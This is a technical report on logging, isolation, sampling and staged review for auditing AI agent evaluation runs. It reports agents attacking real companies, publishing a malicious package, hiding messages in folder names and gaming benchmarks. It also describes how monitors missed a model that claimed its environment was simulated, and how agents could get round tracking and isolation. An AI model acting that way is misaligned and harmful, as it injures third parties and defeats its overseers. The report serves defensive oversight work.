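The logs of who read the records also need protection. METR tried to restrict access to its database's audit log by putting a policy on the log, then by encrypting it with a separate key, but in both tests staff with general permission to read logs could still read it. Access was restricted only when METR denied each role individually permission to read the log or forward it elsewhere. Without the block on forwarding, a monitoring service that copies logs automatically would show them to all its users, and the copy would have its own retention period.

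Hawk's rules for the raw text of model calls are stricter. People can retrieve only the calls made with their own credentials, and the interface has no view for administrators or teams. An auditor who didn't launch run 117 therefore can't use the interface to compare the gateway's text with the transcript. The evaluator has to arrange another form of access in advance, such as emergency access that a second person approves and the system logs.

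Hawk also withholds this text if the model returns hidden reasoning or if its status is unknown. The rule covers requests as well as responses, because an agent's later requests repeat its earlier reasoning. It has two gaps:

- It checks the model that received the call, not the one that wrote the text. If a public model grades run 117, the request to the grader may contain model B's hidden reasoning, and Hawk will release it.
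- It uses the model's current settings, not those at the time of the call. If an operator changes a model's settings later, old text can become readable.

An evaluator can close both gaps by labelling each record when it is written, with the most sensitive category of anything in it.

Investigators may still need an agent's hidden reasoning, as Wijk and colleagues did at OpenAI. It should therefore stay in the archive, with access limited to a few named people.

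### Redaction and deletion

*Redaction* removes sensitive details and keeps the rest of the record. When a reviewer finds a working password in a transcript, the first step is to have the password's owner cancel it, because other copies may exist. The reviewer can then remove the password from the copy that most staff read.

A program can replace each password in a transcript with a code calculated from the password and a secret key. The same password gets the same code in every transcript, so an auditor can still see that two runs used it. Replacing every password with "removed" would destroy this useful evidence. OpenAI, for example, connected its evaluation to the Hugging Face intrusion partly through credentials that appeared in both companies' records.

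Redaction changes a file's hash, so the redacted copy won't match the published Merkle root. The evaluator can keep the original under stricter access and record the redacted copy as a correction. If the original must also be deleted, the evaluator should keep its hash and record who approved the deletion and why. Otherwise, an auditor can't tell an approved deletion from a missing run.

According to METR, Hawk's "delete" command ends a job and removes its sandboxes but keeps the logs. "Purge" permanently erases the job's folder and database rows, although the job stays on the list as deleted. Purging is off by default, and an operator has to turn on two separate settings to enable it. Hawk also blocks purging an eval set until someone has purged every scan that read it, since scan results can quote the transcripts. The gateway's traffic log and its archive of raw text are stored separately,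 so the evaluator has to check those as well.

Retention settings can also delete records. If an operator sets a 30-day limit on the gateway's traffic log, Amazon immediately deletes everything older, and removing the limit won't bring it back. Turning off the archive of runner and sandbox output deletes everything in it. Hawk keeps only three old versions of a file by default, so overwriting a transcript four times can remove the original before its 90 days are up. Changes to retention settings therefore need the same approval as a purge.

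A *preservation order* requires an organisation to keep evidence for a court or regulator. State attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve documents after the July incident. On Hawk, turning off the purge setting blocks new purges and almost all of those already waiting, but it doesn't stop logs from expiring. Whoever receives the order should first copy the logs with the shortest retention periods or extend those periods, because another day's logs expire with each day of delay. Staff who discover an incident themselves should do the same.

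### What the law requires

Few legal rules on record-keeping apply to evaluation logs, and those that do cover only certain organisations:

| Rule | Who and what it covers | Period | Does it reach evaluation logs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Automatic logs from high-risk AI systems, kept by providers and the organisations that use them | At least six months | Generally no |
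| EU AI Act, Articles 11 and 18 | Providers' technical documentation for high-risk systems | 10 years after the system goes on the market | Yes, for test logs in that documentation |
| EU general-purpose AI code of practice | Developers of the most capable models that have signed it | 10 years for model documentation; at least five for data on serious incidents | Partly |
| US memorandum M-21-31 | Federal agencies' information systems | 12 months within quick reach, then 18 in cold storage, for most logs | Only on agencies' systems |

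The AI Act's log-keeping articles cover high-risk systems in operation. High-risk uses include hiring, credit and policing, so a test of a general-purpose model's hacking ability normally falls outside these articles. The Act also exempts research and testing done before a system goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Once a provider sells a high-risk system, however, the system's technical documentation must include test logs and signed test reports.

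The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 for most uses and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Providers need to check the amended text for the date that applies to them.

The code of practice is voluntary. Signatories must describe their evaluations and give the EU's AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, with more on request, but they don't have to keep every transcript. A developer that has deleted its transcripts would struggle to provide more samples. An outside evaluator has no duties under the code unless its contract with the developer creates them.

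M-21-31, an August 2021 memorandum from the White House budget office, covers records such as network, cloud and operating system logs. If a federal agency runs evaluations on its own systems, the memorandum probably covers the infrastructure logs, but it has no category for agent transcripts. It excludes national security systems.

The AI Act's six-month minimum would have covered the April incidents but not the January one. M-21-31's 30 months would have covered all of them. Data protection law can limit retention, because the EU's general rules don't allow organisations to keep personal data longer than they need it. An evaluator therefore needs a written reason for its chosen period, and it can cite the detection lag.

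Contracts can be stricter than any of these rules. If a developer requires an outside evaluator to delete all transcripts 30 days after a test, the evaluator's copy of a run like the one in January would be gone before an auditor could examine it. The two sides could instead agree that the evaluator will seal the transcripts for a year and open them only if an incident comes to light.

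## What supercomputing centres and shared GPU clusters show

Supercomputing centres faced a similar problem long before anyone evaluated AI agents. A supercomputer is a cluster of machines, called *nodes*, that many researchers share. Thousands of their programs can run at once, and the centre has to know whose program used which node and why a program failed. Companies that train machine-learning models on shared clusters need the same information.

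### How Slurm accounts for a job

Many centres run Slurm, an open-source scheduler that the company SchedMD maintains. A *job* in Slurm is a request for processors, memory or whole nodes, together with the commands to run on them. Slurm accounts for a job in five stages:

1. It gives the job a number. A restarted job keeps its number, but each attempt gets its own *SLUID*, an identifier that is unique across the accounting system, as SchedMD's *sacct* explains.
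2. It puts the job's processes in a *control group*, a Linux feature that arranges processes in a tree and limits what each branch can use. Any program the job starts joins the same group, so Slurm can list or stop all of them at once, according to SchedMD's *Control Group in Slurm*.
3. If a user logs in to a node remotely, an add-on checks that the user has a job there. It then "adopts" the login into that job, so that anything the user starts counts towards it. SchedMD's *pam_slurm_adopt* describes this step.
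4. It sends the job's details and resource use to a central database, which can serve several clusters.
5. When the job ends, it stops any processes left in the control group. The centre can add a clean-up script of its own, called an *epilog*.

Control groups would track background programs, which the transcript misses. If run 117's agent leaves one running, the program stays in the run's group, adds to the run's recorded processor time and stops when the run ends.

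Operators have to set up the third stage themselves. CoreWeave's *pam_slurm_adopt* warns that the company's Slurm product for GPU clusters doesn't do it for them. Until they do, any user with a registered key can log in to any compute node and start work that Slurm doesn't track.

### A sample accounting record

Suppose Analyst A submits run 117 to Slurm as a job of its own. The first attempt runs out of memory at 14:40, and a script puts the job back in the queue. The database might then contain these two records, with invented values:

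| Field | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| JobID | 5200 | 5200 |
| SLUID | s41 | s57 |
| User | analyst_a | analyst_a |
| Submit | 13:58 | 14:40 |
| Start and End | 14:00 to 14:40 | 14:42 to 15:50 |
| NodeList | node14 | node09 |
| TotalCPU (processor time) | 3 minutes | 31 minutes |
| MaxRSS (peak memory) | 8.0 GB | 3.1 GB |
| MaxDiskWrite | 0.4 GB | 1.2 GB |
| State | OUT_OF_MEMORY | COMPLETED |
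| SubmitLine | sbatch run117.sh | sbatch run117.sh |

The second attempt starts two minutes late because Slurm normally waits that long before restarting a job. The processor time recorded for the first attempt may be too low, since Slurm can leave out time used by child processes when a job is killed partway.

An auditor could easily overlook the first attempt. By default, Slurm's reporting command shows only the latest record for each job number, so run 117 would look like a single clean success unless the auditor asked for duplicates. The first attempt's output may also be gone, because Slurm overwrites a requeued job's output file by default. Berquist (2020), in the mailing-list post *Dynamically change JobFileAppend?*, asks how to make requeued jobs add to their earlier output instead.

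The record answers some of the six audit questions better than others:

| Question | What Slurm's record provides |
|---|---|
| What was run? | Partly. It has the launch command, but not the model or the prompt. |
| Who launched it, and with what permissions? | Mostly, if the user is a person. It has the user, group and project account. |
| What did it do? | Very little. It has totals for processor time, memory and disk use. |
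| What did it reach over the network, and what left? | No. It can include a traffic total, but no destinations. |
| What did it share with other runs? | Partly. It shows which jobs were on the same node at the same time. |
| Is the record complete and unaltered? | Partly. It shows how each attempt ended, but records can go missing. |

The fifth answer is better than the one a typical evaluation log can give. To find the runs that shared a machine with run 117, the auditor searches for jobs on node14 between 14:00 and 14:40 and on node09 between 14:42 and 15:50. This search can't find runs on other nodes that used the same package cache or database as run 117.

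The State field distinguishes a job that ran out of time from one whose node failed, and for a cancelled job it can include the user who cancelled it.

Slurm measures network traffic for a whole node. According to SchedMD's *slurm.conf*, the figure is correct for a job only if the job runs alone on the node. The same applies to energy and to traffic on shared file systems. If 20 runs share a node, Slurm's figures don't show which of them sent a large upload.

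Slurm can lose job records if its database is down for too long. SchedMD's *Accounting and Resource Limits* explains that Slurm queues records during an outage but starts dropping them once the queue is full. An auditor who finds no record of a job should check for an outage before concluding that the job never ran.

The launch command doesn't show what a script contained or which programs it used. Slurm can store the script and its environment settings, but the settings often include access tokens, so evaluators should be careful with them.

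XALT, a tool developed by supercomputing centres in Texas and Tennessee, adds an identifier to each program when a user builds it and records the libraries that went into it. When the program runs, a small library loads with it and reports the start and end. If a library turns out to be faulty, the centre can look up the affected jobs. But XALT's small library loads through an environment setting that the user's own programs can change, so an agent could avoid it. XALT's records are therefore useful for tracing which programs and libraries a job used, but they are weak evidence that an agent ran nothing else.

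### How centres keep users apart

Research code often has bugs and rarely has much security. Prout, Reuther and colleagues (2024), in *HPC with Enhanced User Separation*, describe how the MIT Lincoln Laboratory Supercomputing Center lets people run it anyway. The center doesn't try to fix every program. It separates the users at each point where they might meet:

- **Processes.** Users can see only their own. This setting had already neutralised a Slurm vulnerability from 2020 before anyone announced it. Approved support staff can switch on a wider view for one login session.
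- **Scheduler data.** Users can't look up each other's jobs, whose names and folder paths may be revealing.
- **Files.** Users can share files only through approved project groups. A change to the kernel stops them from opening a file to everyone, even by accident.
- **Nodes.** Once a user has a job on a node, only that user's other jobs can join it. If a job uses up the node's memory, it can't bring down anyone else's work.
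- **GPUs.** A GPU doesn't clear its memory between jobs, so the epilog script does it. Evaluators need the same step if runs use a GPU one after another.

The center also wrote its own firewall. An ordinary firewall decides by address and port number, which doesn't work well for experimental programs that open unpredictable ports. The center's firewall checks users:

1. A program on one node tries to connect to a program on another.
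2. The receiving node holds the connection and asks the first node which user owns the program that is connecting.
3. It looks up which user owns the program that is listening.
4. It allows the connection if the two users are the same, or if the connecting user belongs to the listening program's group.

An evaluator who logged these checks would know who was at both ends of each internal connection. Connections to the internet would need a separate record, because an outside website won't answer the query.

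Prout and colleagues list the paths that remain open. Users can still read file names in shared temporary folders, use one type of local connection between programs, and communicate directly over InfiniBand, a fast network that can bypass the firewall. Agents could put messages in file names, as agents at OpenAI did with folder names. The paper does not test how much information these paths can carry.

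*High-Performance Computing Security* (SP 800-223), published in February 2024 by NIST, the US standards institute, covers the wider system. Prout and Reuther are among its authors. The guide analyses threats using a reference design with four zones, which Guo (2024), its lead author, lists as access, management, high-performance computing and data storage. People log in through the access zone, the scheduler and administrators' tools belong to the management zone, and users' code runs in the computing zone. A follow-up NIST publication adapts 60 general security controls to supercomputers.

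Most of Hawk fits these zones. Its server is in the access zone, Kubernetes and the token broker are in management, the sandboxes are in computing, and the log store is in data storage. The runner belongs to two zones because it executes task code and holds storage credentials. It therefore needs more protection than the sandboxes.

### What Microsoft learned by joining three logs

Machine-learning clusters provide the best evidence of what auditors gain by combining records. Jeon, Venkataraman and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Large-Scale Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters for DNN Training Workloads*, studied Philly, Microsoft's service for training models. They collected three logs for 96,260 jobs over 75 days in late 2017:

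| Log | What it contained | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduler | When each job arrived, which GPUs it got and how it ended | Whether the GPUs were busy, and why a job failed |
| Program output | Each job's messages and errors | How the hardware was performing |
| Hardware monitor | Usage of every server and GPU, minute by minute | Which job was responsible |

The scheduler log linked the other two by showing which job had each GPU at a given minute, so the researchers could assign the hardware readings to jobs. This worked because Philly never gave one GPU to two jobs at the same time. Tracing an outside request through a sandbox's private address similarly requires a record of which run had that address at the time.

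Jobs had reserved most of the cluster's GPUs, but the hardware log showed that those GPUs were working only about 52% of the time. The scheduler log alone made the cluster look busy.

The combined logs also showed how jobs slowed each other down. Jobs with 16 GPUs used them about 44% of the time when they had two servers to themselves, but only 29% when Philly spread them over eight shared servers. Some of that loss comes from communication between distant machines. To measure the effect of sharing servers, the researchers trained an image-recognition model on two servers and then added other jobs to them. Training slowed from 98 to 76 images per second. An auditor could see the slowdown in the job's own output, but would need the scheduler log to find out that other jobs were running on the same servers.

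About 31% of jobs failed or were stopped by their users, and these jobs used 55% of all GPU time. The scheduler log recorded that a job had failed but usually not the cause, so the researchers wrote more than 230 rules to find causes in the program output. The rules left about 4% of failures unexplained.

Counting how long jobs ran before failing changed which failures mattered most. Problems with saving a model or with communication between a job's processes accounted for only 6% of failures but 36% of that time. A typical syntax error stopped a job within 35 seconds, while a typical communication failure came after 23 hours. This supports the earlier warning against leaving out interrupted runs.

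The researchers found another pattern only when they grouped failures by user. Jobs ran out of ordinary memory 12,076 times, but those jobs came from only 65 users, and one engineer had submitted many jobs with the same fault. The scheduler treated those jobs as unrelated. Evaluators need to group failures in a similar way, for example by image digest or task author, to notice when 50 separate failures have one cause.

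The Microsoft data is nine years old and covers training jobs, which don't choose their own actions as agents do. Later research, such as *Characterization and Prediction of Deep Learning Workloads in Large-Scale GPU Datacenters* (2021), also focuses on using clusters efficiently. These studies support joining logs, but they don't show how well joined logs would expose an agent that was hiding something.

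### 4,000 runs under one account

The easiest way to launch the example eval set on Slurm is a *job array*, a single submission that creates many numbered jobs. According to SchedMD's *Job Array Support*, Slurm allows indexes only up to 1,000 by default. The evaluator can raise this limit or submit four arrays of 1,000 runs, one for each model, with 125 runs live at a time in each.

If the indexes start at 0 and each sample has five epochs in a row, the third epoch of sample 117 has index (117 − 1) × 5 + (3 − 1) = 582. Job numbers are less predictable. In SchedMD's example, array 36 has three tasks with job numbers 37, 38 and 36, so "job 36" can mean either the whole array or its last task. The evaluator should store the array number, the index and the SLUID with the run's UUID.

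Slurm also creates only one record when someone submits a job array. Each task usually gets its own record when it starts. If an operator cancels the array early, the tasks that never started may have no records of their own, so the evaluator needs a separate list of the planned runs.

Automated pipelines usually submit jobs under a service account instead of a person's. Suppose all 4,000 runs use the service account "evalbot", 20 of them share each node, and each agent's commands run directly as part of its job. Lincoln Laboratory's controls would then have this effect on runs 117 and 118:

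| Control | What it checks | Effect between the two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden processes | Who owns each process | Each agent can see and stop the other's programs |
| Private scheduler data | Who owns each job | Each agent can look up every job in the eval set |
| File permissions | Which user and group own each file | Each agent can read and change the other's files |
| User-based firewall | Who owns each end of a connection | The firewall allows the connection |
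| Whole-node scheduling | Whose jobs are already on the node | Slurm can put both runs on one node |
| Login check | Whether the user has a job on the node | Each agent can log in to any node with a live run |

None of these controls separates the two runs, because both use the same user account. The controls still protect other people from evalbot. Prout and colleagues write that their measures limit the damage from a faulty program to one user's account, but here every run in the eval set uses that account.

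Controls that apply to each job still work when jobs share a node. Control groups can confine each run to its own processors, memory and GPUs. HPC Wiki's *Cluster Data Privacy (Admin Guide)* notes that Slurm can also give each job separate temporary folders. Every run still has its own accounting record, so an auditor can often tell the runs apart even though they can interfere with one another.

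Remote logins can make those records inaccurate. When an agent logs in to another node, Slurm queries the first node to find out which job the login came from. If the first node doesn't respond and the user has several jobs on the destination node, Slurm by default picks the newest. With 20 runs on the node, that would be the right run only about once in 20 times, and otherwise the agent's work would be recorded under the wrong run. Operators can configure Slurm to refuse such logins instead.

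An agent that can submit Slurm jobs causes a similar problem. Each new job gets its own number and belongs to evalbot, but Slurm's accounting record has no field for the job that submitted it. If run 117 started a subagent this way, the auditor would have to find the link in the transcript.

A container may not restore the separation either. Supercomputing centres mostly use containers to package software, and Prout and colleagues explain that these containers share the host's network and often its file systems. An agent inside one could therefore still reach evalbot's other runs.

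### A separate account for each run

Lincoln Laboratory's controls can separate runs if each run has its own user account. An agent in run 118 then can't list run 117's processes, open its private files or connect to its programs. If several agents are meant to cooperate, the evaluator can put their accounts in one project group, and the firewall will allow connections between their programs.

The evaluator should never reuse an account name. Slurm's accounting identifies users by name, so a reused name would mix the histories of two runs. If both runs also had the same numeric user ID, the second could end up owning files the first left behind. By default, Slurm accepts only lowercase names, so an account for run nQ4v needs a lowercase identifier that the provenance record links to the UUID.

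Other Slurm fields can hold the information that evalbot used to represent. The eval set's identifier can go in the *workload characterization key*, a label for grouping jobs from different accounts. Slurm can refuse a job if its user doesn't have permission to use the key. The pipeline must separately record that Analyst A launched the run, because the User field now identifies the run.

If every run has its own account, the pipeline has to create 4,000 accounts and submit 4,000 separate jobs, because a job array belongs to the user who submits it. Runs also need more nodes under whole-node scheduling, since 500 live runs fit on 25 nodes when they all run as evalbot but need 500 nodes when each runs as a different user. The evaluator can instead let different users share nodes and put each sandbox in a microVM.

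Separate accounts don't protect a shared kernel. An agent with administrator rights on a node can read every user's files there and interfere with the programs Slurm runs on that node to track jobs. A microVM keeps the agent away from both unless the agent can break out of it.

Outside Slurm, the identity that controls check also has to belong to the run. Hawk's runner credentials identify only the eval set, so a control that relies on them can't separate runs 117 and 118 either.

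### Where the comparison breaks down

Supercomputer users are people who have agreed to terms of use. At Lincoln Laboratory, each project group has a data steward who approves its members and is responsible for how they use the group's data. If a job looks strange, the centre can ask its owner for an explanation or close the owner's account. An agent hasn't agreed to any terms, and its run may have ended long before anyone has a question about it. The person who launched it often can't explain what it did without reading the transcript.

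Billing also helps keep a centre's records accurate. A research group that pays for time it didn't use has a reason to complain, and its complaint may expose an accounting error. Nobody has a similar reason to check whether Slurm credited an hour of work to run 117 or run 118, so evaluators have to test their records deliberately.

Most jobs also don't explore the machine they run on. Prout and colleagues worry mainly about accidental leaks and faulty code, although they also plan for stolen accounts. In May 2020, break-ins by outside attackers forced centres in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom offline. Still, a centre can often tolerate a minor leak between researchers who aren't looking for it, whereas an agent stuck on an impossible task may try every path it can find.

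The most important difference is that accounting measures the resources a job uses, not what the agent does with them. An agent that spends 20 hours attacking a real company's website may use the same processor time, memory and disk space as one that spends 20 hours on the practice target. Slurm would list both jobs as COMPLETED. An auditor can use the record to discover that a transcript is missing its last hour, but needs the transcript and network logs to see which website the agent attacked.

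## How speed and scale trade against oversight

Accounting records can show that run 117's second attempt used 31 minutes of processor time, but someone still has to read the transcript to find out what the agent did. Oversight controls also require computing power and delay each run, but both effects are small for most evaluations. Reviewer time usually limits how many runs an evaluator can launch and still know what happened in them.

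### Computing power

Hawk starts a separate egress proxy for each strict run that may contact named websites, so the cost of this control grows with the number of live runs. METR gives two sets of figures. Where strict runs use Nitro Sandboxes, each proxy reserves 1 CPU and 2 GiB of memory, plus 768 MiB for the overhead of its own microVM. Elsewhere, the proxy runs on gVisor and reserves much less:

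| Proxy runs in | One proxy | 500 proxies |
|---|---|---|
| Nitro Sandbox | 1 CPU, 2.75 GiB of memory, 10 GiB of disk | 500 CPUs, 1,375 GiB of memory, 5,000 GiB of disk |
| gVisor | 0.15 CPU, 0.5 GiB of memory | 75 CPUs, 250 GiB of memory |

If a cloud machine costs 5 cents an hour per CPU, with 4 GiB of memory included, running the proxies for the 16 hours of the 4,000-run example would cost about $400 in Nitro Sandboxes (10 cents a run) or $60 on gVisor (1.5 cents a run).

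The microVM software accounts for very little of Hawk's reservation. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) reports a memory overhead of less than 5 MB per microVM, so 500 of them would need under 2.5 GB. Most of the reservation is for the proxy program and the other software around it.

A run with no internet access needs no proxy. According to METR, a strict Nitro Sandbox that uses no network normally has no network card either, which makes its virtual machine up to one CPU and 128 MiB smaller. The safest network setting therefore also uses the fewest resources. But the change in size can affect scores, and METR warns that results from before and after the change aren't directly comparable.

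The runner also needs more CPU time as the number of live runs grows. Starting many sandboxes at once can leave the runner short of CPU time, and METR's *Runbook* recommends either giving it more CPU or starting the sandboxes more slowly. If the runner then runs out of memory, it has to repeat the whole start-up, so launching too fast can take longer than launching slowly.

### Delay

Some controls make the agent's programs wait. On Kata's two restricted networks, a program can't start until the sandbox software has recorded it. METR measured the effect on half a CPU, using loops that start one program after another:

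| Loops running at once | Starts per second when each waits for its record | Starts per second with no wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 35 | About 410 |
| 8 | About 190 | About 360 |
| 64 | No difference | No difference |

With one loop, each start takes about 26 milliseconds longer, and the processor is probably idle for much of that time. When 64 loops are running, another program is nearly always ready to use the processor.

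The delay is modest for a typical run. If an agent makes 600 tool calls and each one starts ten programs in sequence, the 6,000 starts take 171 seconds instead of 15. The extra time adds about 2% to a two-hour run and about 21 minutes to the whole 4,000-run eval set. A software build that starts 100,000 small programs one at a time would take about 44 minutes longer, which could push a run past its time limit.

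gVisor slows programs in a different way, because it handles their system calls itself. Young, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *The True Cost of Containing*, found that system calls took 2.2 times as long as in an ordinary container, large downloads 2.8 times as long, and opening a file up to 216 times as long. gVisor's developers have since changed how it handles files, so those figures are out of date. They still suggest which tasks to test first: those that open many small files.

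Keeping a complete record can cause delay too. *Dapper* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) describes Google's system for tracing a request through many servers. On a web search cluster, tracing every request raised the average response time by about 16% and cut capacity by 1.5%. Tracing one request in 16 raised the response time by about 2%, which was within the margin of error. Tracing one in 1,024 had no measurable effect.

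Agent evaluations have much less reason to keep only a sample of their traces than Google had with its tracing system, Dapper. Dapper took about 200 nanoseconds to create a trace record, a delay that matters when a search lasts a fraction of a second and involves many machines. At that speed, creating the records for a two-hour agent run with 4,210 events would take under a millisecond. Google could also safely discard most traces because a fault in a heavily used service recurs thousands of times, but an agent may attack a real company in only one run, which a sample could miss.

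### Reviewer time

The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* gives a rare public figure for the cost of a large evaluation. The evaluation cost about $40,000 for 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, or $1.84 a run. The published logs contain 2.5 billion tokens of model calls, or about 115,000 a run.

Reading one of these logs would take a person almost six hours, assuming three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute. Reading them all would take about 125,000 hours, or some 60 working years, though a reader could skip much of the text because agents resend earlier text with each call. The researchers instead used language models to inspect logs. They found agents that had searched for the benchmark on Hugging Face rather than solving the task, and others that had misused credit cards while booking flights.

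At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, having a model read every log once would cost $2,500, about 6% of the cost of the runs. If each transcript were 20 MB, or roughly 5 million tokens, reading all 4,000 in the example once would cost about $20,000.

Rate limits also affect how long a review takes. Wijk and colleagues could at first send 40 million tokens a minute to the model they used to investigate the OpenAI incident. At that rate, reading those 4,000 transcripts would take over eight hours. OpenAI later raised the limit to 400 million, which would cut the time to 50 minutes.

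Investigating a transcript thoroughly costs far more than reading it once. Wijk and colleagues spent about $400,000 in credits on some 1,300 transcripts, roughly $300 each, because they had to ask many questions about each one and check the answers. At that rate, 4,000 transcripts would cost about $1.2 million. Evaluators can afford a quick automated reading of every run, but they have to choose which runs to investigate.

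### What a random sample misses

If an evaluator reviews a random 1% of runs, any particular run has a 99% chance of going unread. The chance of finding at least one of several affected runs is higher:

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − share reviewed)^(number of affected runs)

Anthropic's first search found six affected runs among 141,006. This is how well random samples of different sizes would have done, assuming that reviewers recognise every affected run they read:

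| Share reviewed | Runs to review | Chance of finding at least one of the six |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,410 | 6% |
| 10% | 14,101 | 47% |
| 39% | About 55,000 | 95% |

Reviewers would have to read about 99% of the runs to have a 95% chance of finding all six affected runs. If they recognised only half of the affected runs they read, they would find at least one in a 10% sample just 26% of the time.

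A clean sample is also weak evidence that the rest is clean. If reviewers read 1,410 of the 141,006 runs and find no problems, the true rate of problem runs could still be as high as 0.2% at the 95% confidence level, which is up to 300 runs.

Sampling works well for common behaviour. If agents cheat in 5% of runs, a random sample of 40 of the 4,000 transcripts has an 87% chance of including at least one case. An evaluator can use a sample to estimate how often agents cheat or misread their instructions, but not to audit a particular run, such as run 117, that the sample left out.

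According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's summary of the company's report, Anthropic checked all of the reasoning from its common agent set-ups, 25% of high-impact tool calls from common coding agents, 0.2% of other internal traffic that involved tools, and 0.02% of everything else. The blog notes that the cybersecurity incidents all occurred in the traffic checked at the 0.2% rate.

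The effect of that rate depends on whether the sampler picks whole runs or single model calls. Sampling whole runs would have given a 1.4% chance of selecting at least one of the seven that Anthropic eventually found. Sampling single calls makes a long attack easier to catch. In the most aggressive of the four Claude Opus 4.7 runs, the model took about 150 actions after finding the real company, according to Anthropic. The chance of selecting at least one of those would have been about 26%. Evaluators who publish a sampling rate should say which unit it applies to.

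### More runs bring more exposure

Six in 141,006 is about one run in 23,500. If every run carried that risk independently, larger evaluations would soon make an incident likely:

| Runs | Expected incidents | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.02 | 2% |
| 4,000 | 0.17 | 16% |
| 40,000 | 1.7 | 82% |
| 208,000 (a year of weekly eval sets) | 8.9 | Over 99.9% |

The six runs weren't independent. Four attacked the same company in one exercise, and all six depended on the same mistake about internet access. Counting the three incidents instead of the six runs halves the rate and lowers the estimated risk for 4,000 runs to about 8%. This rate still averages runs that had almost no chance of causing harm with a few that had a substantial chance.

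UK AISI's test shows how much the rate of unauthorised actions depends on test conditions. According to ai.rud.is, the institute ran one challenge 122 times and deliberately gave agents internet access. Agents took unauthorised actions against real targets in ten of those runs. That rate, about one run in 12, is almost 2,000 times Anthropic's average.

An evaluator learns more about risk from counting risky configurations than from counting runs. A thousand more runs in a sealed sandbox add little risk, whereas one new exercise with open internet access and an impossible task may add a lot. The number of runs matters most when a configuration is faulty, because every new run repeats the fault until someone notices. At 250 runs an hour, a fault that goes undetected for a day affects 6,000 runs.

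### When the review queue keeps growing

If 500 runs are live at a time and each lasts two hours, 250 finish every hour. Suppose an automated check flags 2% of them and one reviewer needs 15 minutes for each flagged run. Five flagged runs arrive every hour but the reviewer can clear only four, so the queue grows for as long as the evaluation continues.

The number of live runs has to stay below this limit:

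highest concurrency = reviews per hour × hours per run ÷ share flagged

With the numbers above, that is 4 × 2 ÷ 0.02 = 400. The limit is very sensitive to the share flagged:

| Share flagged | Cases per hour with 500 live runs | Live runs must stay below |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.5 | 800 |
| 2% | 5 | 400 |
| 5% | 12.5 | 160 |
| 10% | 25 | 80 |

These limits assume that someone is reviewing around the clock. If runs continue day and night but the reviewer works only eight hours a day, the limit for a 2% flag rate falls from 400 to 133.

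Running close to the limit also causes long waits, because cases don't arrive evenly and some take longer than others. Under the standard queueing model with random arrivals and review times, the average time from flag to finished review is 1 ÷ (reviews per hour − cases per hour). That is half an hour with 200 live runs and five hours with 380, although the reviewer can in theory keep up with both.

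A single eval set can exceed the limit for a while. After 16 hours at 500 live runs, about 16 cases are waiting for review, and the reviewer can clear them in four hours. After a week without a break, 168 are waiting and the newest will wait 42 hours, longer than any affected run in Anthropic's incidents lasted.

Hiring more reviewers or reducing false alarms raises the limit in proportion. According to ai.rud.is, about 50 cases a week reached manual review at Anthropic. An evaluator with the same capacity and 42,000 finished runs a week could send only 0.12% of them to a person.

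Reviewing is also harder when incidents are rare. If an automated check flags 2% of runs and one run in 23,500 is a real incident, about 470 flagged runs reach the reviewer for each real incident. A reviewer who has dismissed hundreds of false alarms in a row may well dismiss the next flag too quickly. Anthropic acknowledges that human reviewers of its training environments dismissed some correct flags as false positives.

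### Rules, then a model, then a person

Staged review uses cheap checks on every run so that people see only the most suspicious ones:

1. **Rules** search all the records for definite signs, such as an outbound connection from a sandbox that should be offline, a public address in a command, or a missing end marker.
2. **A model** reads the transcripts that the rules select and explains what looks wrong, with references to specific messages.
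3. **A person** reads those messages in context and decides what to do.

If the rules select 400 of the 4,000 runs and the model refers 40 of those to a person, the person can review them in about ten hours. Anthropic's wider search used only the first two stages, the rules and the model, and the rules reduced the number of transcripts Claude had to read by a factor of about 52.

An affected run is lost if any stage misses it. Suppose the rules catch 95% of affected runs, the model recognises 80% of those, and the person confirms 90% of the ones the model recognises. Together they catch 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.90, or about 68%. The rules should therefore err towards selecting too many runs, because the model and the person review only what the rules select. At least one rule should also use a record from outside the transcript, such as the network log, so that detection doesn't depend entirely on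 the agent's own account.

Two tools help with the second stage. Inspect Scout runs *scanners* over large sets of transcripts in parallel. A scanner can be a text search or a question for a model, such as whether the agent tried to leave its sandbox. Users can compare a scanner's results with human labels before they rely on it. Docent is better suited to exploring, when nobody yet knows what to search for. A user describes a behaviour in ordinary language, and the tool finds and groups possible examples.

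Evaluators can measure what the stages miss by inserting transcripts with known problems and counting how many reach a person. Reading a few discarded runs is less informative. If a reviewer checks 60 of the 3,960 discarded runs and finds no problems, up to about 5% of all the discarded runs, or nearly 200, could still have problems.

### Anthropic's tests of its monitors

An *offline monitor* examines a run after the event, while a *live monitor* checks actions as they happen and can block them. Anthropic replayed its first three incidents through several of its monitors. One was a live classifier from Claude Code's "auto mode", which blocks dangerous actions. Another was an offline monitor that uses Claude Opus 4.8 to read the transcript:

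| Run | Actions the auto-mode classifier would have blocked | Result from the offline monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious package | 66% | Probably missed: flagged about 1% of actions |
| Claude Opus 4.7, which attacked a real company | 55% | Caught: flagged about 50% of actions during the attack |
| Internal research model, which broke into a company's application | 7% | Caught, but probably only because the model had written about the harm it caused |

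The monitor missed actions by Mythos 5 because the model claimed in writing that its environment was simulated. When the researchers removed the model's reasoning and left only the instructions, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions.

Removing the reasoning from every transcript wouldn't solve the problem. In the internal research model's run, the monitor flagged nothing in the instructions, tool calls or results, so it would have missed that incident without the reasoning. An evaluator could have the monitor read each transcript twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and review the run if either reading flags it. This would roughly double the amount the monitor reads and produce more false alarms.

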